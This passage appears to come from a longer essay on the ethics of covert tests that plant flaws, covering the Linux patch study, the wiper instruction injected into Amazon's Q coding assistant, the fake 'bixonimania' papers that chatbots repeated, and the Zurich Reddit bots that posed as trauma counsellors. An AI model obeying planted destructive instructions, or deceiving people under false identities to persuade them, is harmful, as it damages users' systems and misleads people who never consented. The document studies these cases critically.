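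The researchers also said that the Linux community already knew contributors could introduce bugs, deliberately or not, and that earlier papers had shown this. The maintainers lacked time. In a reply to Tesio, the kernel developer Willy Tarreau (2021) asked whether Tesio had any consideration for people who review patches in the evening in their spare time. Tarreau wrote that everyone had always known more reviewers would help, but that nobody had the time.

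Another LWN commenter replied that someone senior authorizes phishing tests and that employees have usually accepted terms of use that allow monitoring. The Linux maintainers had no such arrangement with the University of Minnesota. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, told a reporter that he didn't think the affair had been a huge deal technically, but that it was "obviously a breach of trust".

### What other developers and researchers think

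The best available evidence on whether these complaints were typical is a survey by Feitelson. In October and November 2021, about six months after the ban, Feitelson invited 2,000 randomly chosen active GitHub developers and 151 software engineering researchers to take part. About 9% of the developers and 30% of the researchers replied. After some reclassification, the sample was 168 developers and 56 researchers.

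Most respondents in both groups thought the ban was justified, and nearly all the rest thought it was somewhat exaggerated. Hardly anyone thought there was nothing wrong with the study. Developers most often chose the risk of distributing buggy code as its worst offense, while researchers most often chose the waste of maintainers' time.

The researchers and developers were less united about the IRB's decision that the study was not human research. Only about 13% of each group agreed with it. A clear majority of the researchers said the board was wrong, but the remaining developers split evenly between that answer and "hard to tell".

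Survey respondents also considered whether anyone could ethically test how well maintainers detect buggy code. Many researchers, and a fair number of developers, would accept such a test only with informed consent, even if that made the test somewhat less valid. But many developers would accept approval from the project's leaders, even if the affected maintainers weren't asked. Most respondents objected to experimenters who engage developers without telling them about the experiment. Opinions about experimenters who announce the experiment but mislead developers about its details were spread almost evenly from no concern to extreme concern.

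People with strong views were probably more likely to answer, as Feitelson acknowledges, and those who did not care about ethics probably deleted the invitation. The survey is therefore better evidence of what concerned developers object to than of how many developers object. Its most useful finding is that even in this group, many were open to covert tests if someone in charge of the project agreed.

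The kernel's opt-in rule is stricter than that. The rule, which followed the board's recommendation of a best-practices document for researchers, requires each developer's own agreement after full disclosure, so approval from the project's leaders would not be enough. A general agreement to be tested at some unknown time might not be enough either, depending on what "full disclosure" means. ACM Queue's *Beyond the Repository* also supports caution, advising researchers to treat open-source projects as systems in live use because some of them run medical devices or help determine who is eligible for benefits.

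### Which failings were avoidable?

Wu and Lu could have avoided much of what went wrong without giving up secrecy. They could have asked the project's leaders for permission while keeping the patches secret from the maintainers who would review them. In their withdrawal letter, they called this the appropriate way to do such work. They could have described the experiment fully to the IRB before sending any patches. They could also have told the maintainers afterwards that they had been part of a study. Pointing out a bug in a patch did not tell them this, and the program committee criticized the lack of debriefing.

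The researchers also chose to use real bugs in a live project. To show that disguised flaws could get past reviewers at all, they could have begun with an announced test on a simulated project. They did not say which patches they had sent until after the ban, so until then nobody else could check their assurance that Linux was safe. They withheld this information to protect the maintainers' identities, but a few trusted people at the project could have checked the patches in confidence.

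Even a careful version of the study would have wronged the maintainers in other ways if they had not agreed to be tested. One maintainer responded to a faulty patch by suggesting improvements, apparently believing the sender was an inexperienced contributor. Smaller patches might have taken less of that maintainer's time, but the maintainer would still have been helping a beginner who did not exist, with no chance to refuse to take part in the test.

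Damage to trust is also hard to avoid, although its size depends on how people react. The maintainers chose to re-examine hundreds of honest patches, and a calmer response might have taken less work. But once they learned that a research group had deceived them, they had good reason to doubt what else it had sent. The damage also affected other researchers. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, a 2023 paper based on an ordinary survey of software developers, reports recruiting participants "with extreme caution" because of the fallout from the Minnesota study.

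## Is a planted exploit harmless if it cannot run?

A planted exploit that cannot run is much safer than a working one, but it can still do harm. It may turn out to be runnable after all. It takes up people's time, and it can persist and spread after the test ends. People who find it cannot tell that it is fake, so they may respond at great expense. Once they learn the truth, they may trust their colleagues and contributors less.

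Two cases test the claim that inert material is harmless. In 2025, an outsider planted an instruction in an Amazon product and later called the instruction defective by design. In 2024, a Swedish team published fake papers about a made-up disease, which contained nothing that could run. The Linux study does not test the claim because it used real bugs.

### The defective instruction in Amazon Q

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant that many programmers use through an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, someone outside Amazon added instructions to the extension for the assistant to destroy the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon did not notice the instructions and shipped them to users in version 1.84.0. Lazzaro (2025), in *AI coding tools exploded in 2025*, reports that this version passed Amazon's checks and was publicly available for two days.

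The outsider then went to the press, and 404 Media broke the story on July 23 in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The outsider claimed to have had enough access to do much more damage. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the outsider described the planted text as "designed to be defective" and as a warning, meant to show whether Amazon would publicly admit to bad security. By that account, this was a covert test that used an inert exploit and that nobody at Amazon had approved.

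Amazon first said that the incident had not affected any end users, but within days it found that the code had reached their systems, according to iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running*. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, explained in its bulletin *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that a syntax error, a mistake in the way the code was written, had kept it from doing damage.

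*CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's public National Vulnerability Database (NVD), gives a more precise description. It describes the injected code as "inert" but adds that the code ran whenever a user launched the extension. The syntax error only prevented the code from passing its instruction to the assistant. Amazon rated the flaw medium severity, 5.1 out of 10, even though the code could not do what it appeared to do.

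"Inert" can therefore mean several things. The code may never run, it may run and fail, or it may run successfully and do something harmless. These differ in how easily someone could make the code dangerous by accident. If a tester leaves out the destructive part, nobody can activate it by tidying up the code. But if only a typing mistake keeps the code from working, a developer or an AI tool that corrects it could turn a fake attack into a real one.

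### Why an outsider's word is weak assurance

The syntax error is consistent with the outsider's story, but equally consistent with an attacker's mistake. AWS established that the code failed, but not whether the outsider meant it to. Anyone whose attack had failed would have an obvious reason to call it a warning afterwards. A written description of the defect, left with a trusted third party before the release, would have been much better evidence of the outsider's intentions.

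An honest outsider can also be wrong about whether code is inert, because that depends on the software around it. An outsider cannot know every version and configuration that customers use, or how the company will alter the code before release. In the opening case, the researcher might be right that no attacker can reach the fake hole, but an engineer on another team could later add a feature that opens a path to it.

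Once the company discovers the planted exploit, it also has to decide whether the person who deceived it about the change is now telling the truth about the danger, and whether that person planted others without mentioning them. Last Week in AWS, a publication that covers Amazon's cloud business, called the outsider "hardly a credible source" and said that intent was beside the point when someone had that much access.

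The same article questioned Amazon's assurance that customers had suffered no damage, since any trace of damage would have been on the customers' own machines. AWS later reported that a syntax error had kept the code from delivering its instruction, which answers much of this objection because there would be no damage to find. But that reassurance came from inspecting the code after its release. While the company was distributing version 1.84.0, only the person who had tampered with it could have vouched for its safety.

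### The invented disease

A fake scientific paper might seem the safest thing to plant because it has no code to go wrong. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented "bixonimania", a condition of sore eyes and discolored eyelids that they blamed on blue light from screens. They wanted to test whether AI developers' filters would keep obvious misinformation out of chatbots' answers. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an investigation by the journal *Nature*, reports that they published two blog posts and uploaded two papers to a preprint server, where scientists share work before peer review.

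The team marked the papers as fake in ways that no attentive reader could miss. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the lead author's name means "the Lying Loser" and that neither his university nor its city exists. The papers thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and credited funding to the Galactic Triad. At least one included a statement that the whole paper was made up. She also says the team consulted physicians, patients and others to make the project as harmless as possible, and took advice from an ethics consultant.

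Chatbots soon repeated the invention. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match. Some of the questions named the disease, but others only described discolored eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström tried describing symptoms, the chatbot suggested bixonimania only after ruling out more likely causes such as allergies, which probably limited how many real patients heard of it.

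The disease then entered the medical literature. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. One sentence of its discussion called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited a source for it. The journal retracted the article after *Nature* contacted it. According to the retraction notice, quoted in Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, one reason was that the article contained three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease".

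The three dermatologists were careless, since a glance at the preprint would have warned them. Their 250 patients shared none of that carelessness. They had no connection to the Swedish project and had agreed to be examined for research that the journal no longer endorses.

Osmanovic Thunström says the chatbots treated bixonimania as better established once the dermatologists' article in a peer-reviewed journal had mentioned it. The article repeated the name and the supposed cause but none of the jokes, so a person or chatbot that read about the disease there had no sign that it was fake.

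### Can a tester blame the people who were fooled?

The best defense of the bixonimania project is that other people's negligence caused the harm and the project exposed that negligence. Alex Ruani, a misinformation researcher at University College London who was not involved, called it "a master class on how mis- and disinformation operates". The absurd labels made the result more persuasive, because if a chatbot repeats claims from a paper openly labeled as false, its developers can hardly expect it to reject a careful forgery.

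But a tester who suspects that a safeguard will fail cannot also rely on that safeguard to contain the test. The labels protected people who read the papers, and the project was partly meant to test whether anyone did. Likewise, if Amazon's checks were as poor as the outsider believed, the outsider had no reason to expect them to stop the planted text from reaching customers.

The length of the project is harder to defend than its design. Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, asks whether the team should have left the preprints online. By April 2024, the team could already show that chatbots would repeat the invention. Yet the server posted the second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, on May 6, and did not withdraw it until April 10, 2026, within days of *Nature*'s report. The dermatologists' article appeared in November 2024. If the team had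 withdrawn both papers and explained the hoax that spring, the article might never have mentioned the disease. The team would then have missed its second finding, that scientists cite papers they have not read, but obtaining that finding harmed people who had no part in the project.

### Why withdrawing an item does not recall it

Preprint servers usually leave a public trace when they withdraw a paper. Under the policy in bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), a withdrawn paper stays in the article's history as part of the scientific record, and other services record the withdrawal when they next index the site. People who saved a copy earlier may never hear about it.

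Withdrawn papers can also return. In 2023, the server that later hosted the bixonimania papers took down a preprint about millipedes after a researcher named Enghoff found that it cited work he had never written. The preprint later reappeared, according to Retraction Watch's *Withdrawn AI-written preprint on millipedes resurfaces, causing alarm* (2023). A 2015 April Fools' article about a man with his heart in his abdomen resurfaced a decade later as a supposedly genuine case report, as described in The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report*. *Scientific Hoaxes and the Predatory Paradox* reports that some hoax papers are still cited after retraction.

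AI training makes recall even harder. Osmanovic Thunström designed her project around Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been copying web pages since 2007 and whose archive many AI developers use. Deleting a fake paper's original page does not remove the copies that developers have already downloaded from such an archive. If a developer then trains a model on one of those copies, the paper's influence is spread across the model's parameters and mixed with that of the other training data, so there is no separate record to delete. The developer can retrain the model without the paper, which is expensive, or train it further to give a different answer, which may not work for every way of asking the question.

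The bixonimania case does not prove that the fake papers entered any model's training. Chatbots repeated claims about the disease within weeks, whereas developers usually take months to train and release a new model, so the early answers probably came from live web searches. That would be better for a tester, because a search tool stops finding a page soon after someone removes it. But nobody outside the AI companies can check whether the chatbots got the claims from search, training or both. As late as March 2026, ChatGPT called bixonimania "probably a made-up" label when *Nature* asked about it, then described it as real a few days later.

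Publicity has probably done more than withdrawal to correct the error. After *Nature*'s report, several chatbots began to give accurate answers, and anyone who now searches for the disease will find articles about the hoax. This is a reason to debrief the public promptly, but a debrief corrects only the systems and people that encounter it.

Researchers can study the same weakness without publishing false claims. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) reports what it calls an "ethically contained" experiment on how fabricated data affects AI research agents.

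### Time, alarm and trust

Even a planted item that never escapes takes time to review while real changes wait, and it can cause much more disruption if people notice that it looks dangerous. They have to respond as if it is dangerous because they cannot wait to find out whether its author meant any harm. AWS revoked and replaced credentials, removed the planted code, withdrew the affected version and released a new one. It also told everyone who had installed the old version, including developers with their own modified copies, to stop using it.

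Some of this work should not count against the outsider, because Amazon already had the weakness and would have needed to repair it anyway. But if the outsider had reported the weakness without planting anything, nobody would have had to remove version 1.84.0 from customers' machines. A false alarm can also lead people to investigate or suspect the innocent. The Linux maintainers re-examined hundreds of honest patches, and one NeurIPS reviewer suspected innocent people of cheating after finding the organizers' hidden text.

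Lost trust is harder to weigh, because some of it may be deserved. Customers who assumed that Amazon carefully checked every change to its assistant have learned that it did not. Last Week in AWS complained of learning about the incident from the press instead of from Amazon, and McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, concluded that the company had failed the outsider's test of whether it would admit the problem. Amazon published a bulletin on the evening the story broke, and the government database had an entry by July 29, so the criticism applies mainly to the days before.

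Other losses of trust are undeserved. Maintainers may treat honest volunteers' contributions with new suspicion. Frequent tests could also slow the response to a real attack, because a safety analyst who has investigated several staged incidents may assume that the next alarming log is another test.

### What might a test with inert exploits cost?

In the opening case, we can roughly compare the staff time used with the risk to customers. Suppose the researcher plants ten fake holes, and the engineer and her colleagues spend a total of one hour on each. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that at least one hole reaches customers before anyone removes it.

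If that happens, the company spends 800 hours on its response, the equivalent of 20 people working for a week, and its customers have to install an update. SC Media reports that Amazon's extension had more than 964,000 installations by July 2025, but that is the total since its launch, and many of those users would not have had the affected version. If a tenth as many customers, or 96,400, each spend five minutes updating, that adds about 8,030 hours, for a total clean-up of about 8,830 hours.

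Expected cost = reviewing time + (chance of escape × clean-up time)

= 10 + (0.01 × 8,830) ≈ 98 hours

All of these inputs except the number of installations are invented, so the total matters less than how it changes with each input.

| Change to the assumptions | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| None | 98 hours |
| Each fake hole takes two hours to review, not one | 108 hours |
| 1% of 964,000 installations need an update, not 10% | 26 hours |
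| All 964,000 installations need an update | 821 hours |
| The chance of escape is 0.1%, not 1% | 19 hours |
| The chance of escape is 10%, not 1% | 893 hours |

Doubling the reviewing time barely changes the result. The number of customers and the chance of escape both change it greatly, but the company can look up how many customers it has. The chance of escape is the main source of uncertainty because it is very difficult to measure and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. By the same arithmetic that applies to planted items, the company would need 299 trial runs without an escape to show that the chance was below 1%. Reviewing time outweighs the expected harm from an escape only if the chance of escape is less than about 1 in 880.

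In this estimate, about 80 of the 98 expected hours fall on customers, who never agreed to the test and may never learn of it.

The estimate so far assumes that the holes are certainly inert. Suppose an escaped hole has a 1% chance of working, and that each of the 96,400 customers would then lose an eight-hour working day. This adds 77 hours (0.01 × 0.01 × 96,400 × 8) and brings the total to about 175. Being 99% sure that an exploit is inert is therefore not good enough for a product with so many users.

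None of these figures includes lost trust, or the benefit of finding a weakness before an attacker does. They also do not apply to material that a tester deliberately publishes, as the bixonimania team did. The chance of escape is then 100%, so the expected cost includes the full cost of cleanup, if cleanup is possible.

### What would make inertness credible?

Before the test, someone who knows the surrounding software well and did not build the exploit should try to make it work in an isolated copy of that software, including after the kinds of repair that a developer or an AI tool might make. They should check again if the software changes during the test. The safest design leaves out the harmful part, so that the exploit only looks dangerous.

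Something other than the safeguard under test has to contain a planted exploit. In the opening case, the company could add a separate block that stops any release containing a planted change, whatever the AI reviewer and the engineer decide. An outside researcher cannot install such a block without the company's help. A promise to withdraw the change in time is a poor substitute, because the researcher might fall ill, lose access to the account or miss the message that the engineer has approved it.

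Someone other than the tester should also keep a register of every planted item, with its location, purpose and date of planting. The developers of the open language model Apertus did something similar with their own training data. *Apertus* (2025) reports that they planted 50 short conversations, each twice, to study data poisoning. They chose harmless behaviors that later training could easily overwrite, kept the number very small and published all of the conversations, so anyone who uses the model or its data can find out what was planted.

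The register of planted items cannot be public while a test is secret, but whoever holds it can record a digital fingerprint of each item, a short code computed from the file's contents. AWS published such a fingerprint for the compromised version of its extension so that people could recognize it. Fingerprints identify only exact copies, so the register also needs a description of each item to help people find altered copies.

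Every item needs a removal date, and the person who holds the register should enforce it even if the tester wants more data. The item should be removed sooner if the test has already answered its question. With such a rule, the bixonimania papers could have been removed after weeks instead of almost two years.

Finally, the tester should rehearse the withdrawal before planting anything that looks dangerous. The company could send a harmless, clearly marked change through the same pipeline, then try to remove it from every branch, backup and customer installation it reached. AWS could stop distributing version 1.84.0, but it had to ask customers to remove the copies they already had. If the rehearsal leaves copies that nobody can remove, the tester should run the real test only inside a sealed copy of the pipeline. False material that web crawlers could collect for AI training should also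 stay inside a sealed copy, because no rehearsal can show that the tester could get it back.

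## What do ethics boards approve, and what do they miss?

If the researcher in the opening case works at a US university, an institutional review board (IRB) may have to approve the test before it starts. An IRB has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the university. It can approve a study, require changes or forbid it. Its powers come from the Common Rule, the main US regulations on research with human subjects. A covert test can fall outside those regulations even if it deceives people or puts them at risk.

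### Who counts as a human subject?

eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the federal government's online edition of the rule, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. It defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information, either by dealing with the person or by using private information that identifies them. Dealing with a person includes communicating with them and changing their surroundings for the research.

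The engineer seems to meet this definition. The researcher sends her a change, reads her reply and analyzes whether she noticed the hole. Leaving her name out of the data doesn't change this, because identifying information matters only if the researcher never interacted with her. Wu and Lu's point that they collected no personal data therefore doesn't settle whether the Linux maintainers were human subjects.

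A board could still decide that the study is about the company's review process and not the engineer, much as the Minnesota IRB did with the Linux study. The idea is sensible, since someone who phones a shop to ask when it closes learns about the shop, not the person who answers. But whether the engineer overlooked a security hole is a fact about her, even if the researcher mainly wants to study her company.

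A study that tests only the AI reviewer may formally have no human subject, because software is not a living individual. If the researcher records only the AI's verdict, the study collects no information about the engineer. If the researcher also records what the engineer did, the engineer becomes a human subject.

The classification therefore depends on what the researcher writes down. The test deceives the engineer and exposes the product's users to the same danger whether or not the researcher records her decision. A researcher could avoid review by collecting less data, which would make the test less informative but no safer. Under the rule, however, a researcher who starts by studying only the AI reviewer and later wants to analyze the engineer's comments must first get the IRB's approval.

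### When can an IRB allow deception?

The Common Rule exempts some low-risk research from most of its requirements, including "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless activities such as playing an online game. The participants must be adults who agree in advance. If the researcher plans to deceive them, they must also agree in advance to be kept unaware of the study's nature or purpose, or misled about it.

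The engineer in the opening case agreed to nothing, so the exemption does not apply. Standing consent might satisfy the condition on deception, but the researcher must also have no reason to think participants will find the activity offensive or embarrassing. An engineer who learns that she approved a fake security hole may well be embarrassed. A test that has no human subject doesn't need the exemption because the rule doesn't apply to it.

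Without an exemption, the researcher needs the engineer's informed consent unless the IRB waives it. To waive consent, the board must find and document that the study meets all of these conditions.

| Condition for waiving consent | How it applies to the engineer |
|---|---|
| The research poses no more than minimal risk to the subjects. | Reviewing one more change is ordinary work. But a record of her mistake could cost her a promotion or her job, so the researcher would have to keep it from her employer. |
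| The researcher could not practicably do the study without the waiver. | This is true only if the claim needs a covert test and standing consent would spoil the result. |
| Any identifiable private information is necessary in that form. | The researcher can usually record that an engineer missed the hole without recording which one. |
| The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare. | If informed consent is itself one of these rights, no waiver could ever meet this condition, so boards must read it more narrowly. |
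| Whenever appropriate, the subjects receive further information afterwards. | The researcher should debrief her. |

"Minimal risk" means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. A board can also alter consent instead of waiving it, for example by letting the researcher tell the company's engineers that a test is coming but not when. Covert and partly covert tests can pass this kind of review. IRBs approved Shah's experiment with a flawed paper and a 2025 test in which human reviewers assessed papers written by an AI system called the AI Scientist.

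These conditions deal almost entirely with the subjects, as does the general standard for approving a study, which requires the risks to subjects to be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. Customers who install the product are not subjects, so a board could approve the test without asking how the researcher would keep the fake hole away from them. The rule does require procedures for promptly reporting unexpected problems that involve risks "to subjects or others", but these apply only after a problem has occurred.

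### Why most company tests escape these rules

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. US universities generally require a board's approval for other research on people too (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, 2025). A company that pays for a covert test of its own engineers usually doesn't need such approval.

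The company's test may not count as research if managers only want to know whether their own pipeline works, because they are not trying to produce generalizable knowledge. Planning to publish would weaken that argument, but the company would still be outside the rule unless it had a federal grant or some other federal connection. A university partner would usually involve its own IRB. The rule also excludes authorized operations in support of national security, so a defense agency's red team would not ordinarily need IRB approval.

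A professor may need a board's permission for a test that an AI company can run without any outside ethics review. The company has authority over its pipeline that the professor lacks. But its engineers have more to fear from a test the company runs, because the person who learns of their mistakes may decide their pay.

### The Reddit experiment: good advice with no force

An ethics committee can recognize a study's problems and still be unable to stop it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested how persuasive AI could be by using it to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The forum's volunteer moderators enforce a ban on AI-generated comments, and the researchers did not tell them about the experiment until it was over.

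The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers counted how often users awarded these comments a "delta", the forum's symbol for an argument that changed someone's view. In some comments, the AI claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counselor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

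The researchers also had an AI model guess users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting histories, to make the comments more persuasive. The researchers had not asked the users for consent, but their instructions to this model, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, said that the users had given informed consent and that the model did not need to worry about ethics or privacy.

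A researcher presented the project to the ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024. It was the only one of four proposed studies that used AI bots, Swissinfo reports. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

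The researchers could not have followed the last piece of advice and still run the experiment as planned, because the forum banned AI comments. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's recommendations are not legally binding and that the researchers themselves are responsible for carrying out a project. An IRB reviewing the study under the Common Rule could have refused to approve it.

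The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment in late April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that the researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the importance of the topic made the study crucial. They said they had checked every comment by hand to make sure it was not harmful.

The moderators complained to the university about "serious gaps" in its ethics review (quoted in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). The ethics committee investigated, and the principal investigator received a formal warning. The moderators had also asked the university to block publication, but it replied that the committee had no power to do so and that the study had produced important insights at minimal risk.

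Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. Reddit also banned the accounts. The university then announced that the researchers had decided not to publish. It also said the committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments on them.

The university's description of the risks as minimal is hard to accept. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, lists the tests an ethics committee should apply before it waives consent. They closely resemble the US conditions: the risks should be no greater than those of daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, the knowledge should be worth the deception, and the researchers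 should debrief people as soon as possible. Hurst adds that people should then be able to withdraw their data. Hurst thinks the comments from a fake trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the study from the low-risk category, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life.

Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, just as a researcher who wants to study a school first asks its administration. But Hurst concedes that a committee might not have foreseen which identities the AI would claim. This is a new difficulty for ethics boards. They can read a survey's questionnaire before approving it, but in Zurich an AI model wrote the material during the experiment. If a tester plans to let an AI write fake code changes or fake logs, a board would need to see samples and set limits on what the AI may produce.

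Some of the possible harm was to the forum itself. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. A commenter at Retraction Watch replied that this trust was "misplaced to begin with". The commenter may be right, since other people may also run secret bots on Reddit. But that is a reason to warn users about bots, and it doesn't permit researchers to add more.

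There was a safer way to study part of the question. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That test could not show whether an AI comment would change someone's mind in a live conversation, but it deceived nobody on the forum.

### The privacy-request study: no human subjects, many unhappy people

The Zurich committee gave advice, but Princeton University's IRB did not have to judge whether a 2021 study of privacy law was acceptable, because it ruled that the study was not human-subjects research.

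Teixeira, Mayer and Acar, researchers at Princeton and at Radboud University in the Netherlands, studied how websites respond when people ask about their rights to personal data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). Their software searched popular websites for a suitable email address. If it rated an address as fairly likely to be suitable, it sent a message describing the study. If it rated the address higher still, it sent one or several messages that imitated inquiries from real users. The team compared this to "secret shopper" research, in which a researcher poses as an ordinary customer.

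The imitation inquiries did not mention Princeton or research, and they asked for a response within 45 days. MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reports that some recipients feared an investigation or a lawsuit. A privacy lawyer quoted in Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021) said that even an experienced specialist would need to do some research to answer. Many businesses would therefore have to pay outside lawyers.

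Large companies employ people to answer such questions, but the recipients also included nonprofits and bloggers, according to MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also warned, in *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests* (2021), that the study may have made it harder for members of the public who never received a message to exercise their privacy rights. This could be because a website that has answered one fake request may doubt the next real one.

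The team explained the IRB's ruling by saying that the study concerned websites' policies and practices and that the emails did not ask for personally identifiable information. That reasonably describes an email to a large company's privacy department. It fits much less well when one person writes a blog, runs the website and answers the mail, because the website's practices are then what that person does. In the essay *FLOSS developers and open web activists are people too*, a developer similarly criticizes the label "not a human subject study". The same problem would arise in a covert test of an open-source project with a single maintainer.

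The team stopped sending emails on December 15, 2021. Mayer, the principal investigator, apologized and took responsibility. The researchers sent recipients a follow-up message that identified the study and told them to disregard the earlier email. By the end of the month, they had deleted every response.

*No Humans Here* (Pater, Fiesler and Zimmer, 2022) warns against treating a ruling like Princeton's as ethical approval. A board that finds a study has no human subjects has not judged whether the study is ethical, and an exemption only releases a study from further review. The paper is written as an invented IRB memo about a public-health project. After the researchers publish their data, strangers use it to identify and expose people. The fictional board explains that it can assess only the research as the team would have proposed it, not what happened afterward. Fiesler later called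 the Zurich experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen.

### The Menlo Report and its four principles

Security researchers have their own ethical guidance, which covers more people than the Common Rule does. The Menlo Report, which the IEEE committee used to judge the Linux study, adapts older medical research principles to information technology. Sri Ramulu and colleagues say this was needed because technology research moves faster and at a much larger scale than traditional medical research, and can harm people who are not its subjects.

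Its four principles apply to the opening case as follows:

- Respect for persons includes informed consent. The engineer had no chance to refuse.
- Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing risks against benefits. The researcher must consider the product's users as well as the engineer.
- Justice concerns who bears the burdens and who benefits. The engineer does extra work, and the researcher gets a publication.
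- Respect for law and public interest includes obeying the law and being open and accountable about the research. The researcher acted without the company's authority, under a false identity.

The US Department of Homeland Security has since marked the Menlo Report as archived, without naming a replacement. This changes little in practice, since the report was never binding and conferences still refer to it. But the lack of a replacement leaves the field with standard guidance that predates AI code reviewers. Some researchers interviewed for *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a 2026 study by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, found the report hard to act on and too focused on the problems of its time.

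### What security conferences added

Unlike IRBs, conferences can refuse to publish a paper, whatever an IRB decided. Hantke and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, half senior and half junior. USENIX Security's call for papers first mentioned ethics in 2013, in a single sentence. In 2022, USENIX Security and the IEEE symposium that had accepted the Linux paper introduced ethics committees. Interviewees attributed the change partly to the controversy over that paper.

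A conference ethics committee usually sees only the papers that ordinary reviewers flag. One or two members read each paper and send questions to its authors. The committee then makes a recommendation, and the program chairs decide whether to accept the paper. Chairs have sometimes published a controversial paper with a statement about its ethics on the first page. Some interviewees saw this as a useful warning to others, while some thought it set a bad precedent.

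USENIX Security went further in 2025 by requiring an ethics section in every paper. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) requires a "stakeholder-based ethics analysis" or a justified alternative. Authors must identify everyone the research could affect, including companies, society and the research team. They must describe the possible harms and what they did to reduce them, and explain separately why they decided to do the research and to publish it. The chairs can reject a paper without review if the analysis is missing or inadequate.

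The rules for experiments on live systems without consent are especially relevant to covert tests because they cover the service provider and its users even when a test targets only an AI reviewer and an IRB would find no human subject. Researchers must first analyze what could go wrong for the provider, including lost staff time, and for ordinary users. They should reduce even small risks by running a smaller experiment or choosing another method, even a more difficult one. They must also report which risks remained and why they couldn't remove them.

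The rules on deception are more flexible. Authors must carefully consider whether they need to deceive anyone and discuss the decision in the paper. In its 2025 guidelines, USENIX explicitly called it unethical to foresee harm, proceed anyway and then document how other researchers might avoid it. USENIX also rejects the defense that an earlier study did the same thing, so researchers running a new covert test could not simply point to Shah's experiment or the ICML check.

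The main weakness of all these measures is that they come late. A committee that reads a finished paper can protect readers and discourage imitators, but it cannot give back the time an overseer spent on a fake change. Davis and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers identify stakeholders when they set their goals and again when they work out the study's details, while they can still change the method.

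### How well does ethics review work in practice?

Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024 and interviewed 24 researchers, some of whom had also served as reviewers or on ethics committees. The papers discussed ethics inconsistently, focusing on board approval, protecting human subjects and the responsible disclosure of flaws. They rarely discussed whether the benefits of the research outweighed its harms. This omission is serious for covert tests, because the only way to justify one is to weigh what it will reveal against what it will do to people.

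Researchers may have discussed ethics at length even if their paper doesn't mention it. The researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed strongly wanted to act ethically, but they differed in the values they considered, how they reached decisions and what they decided. One interviewee had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

Neither set of interviews can show how common an opinion is among security researchers. People who care about ethics were probably more likely to take part in the 2026 study, as its authors acknowledge, which makes the participants' complaints about ethics review particularly interesting. Two junior researchers said they copied from other papers or used a language model to write their ethics sections. A former program chair said "almost anyone I've talked to hates" the mandatory ethics section.

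### Too little review, or too much?

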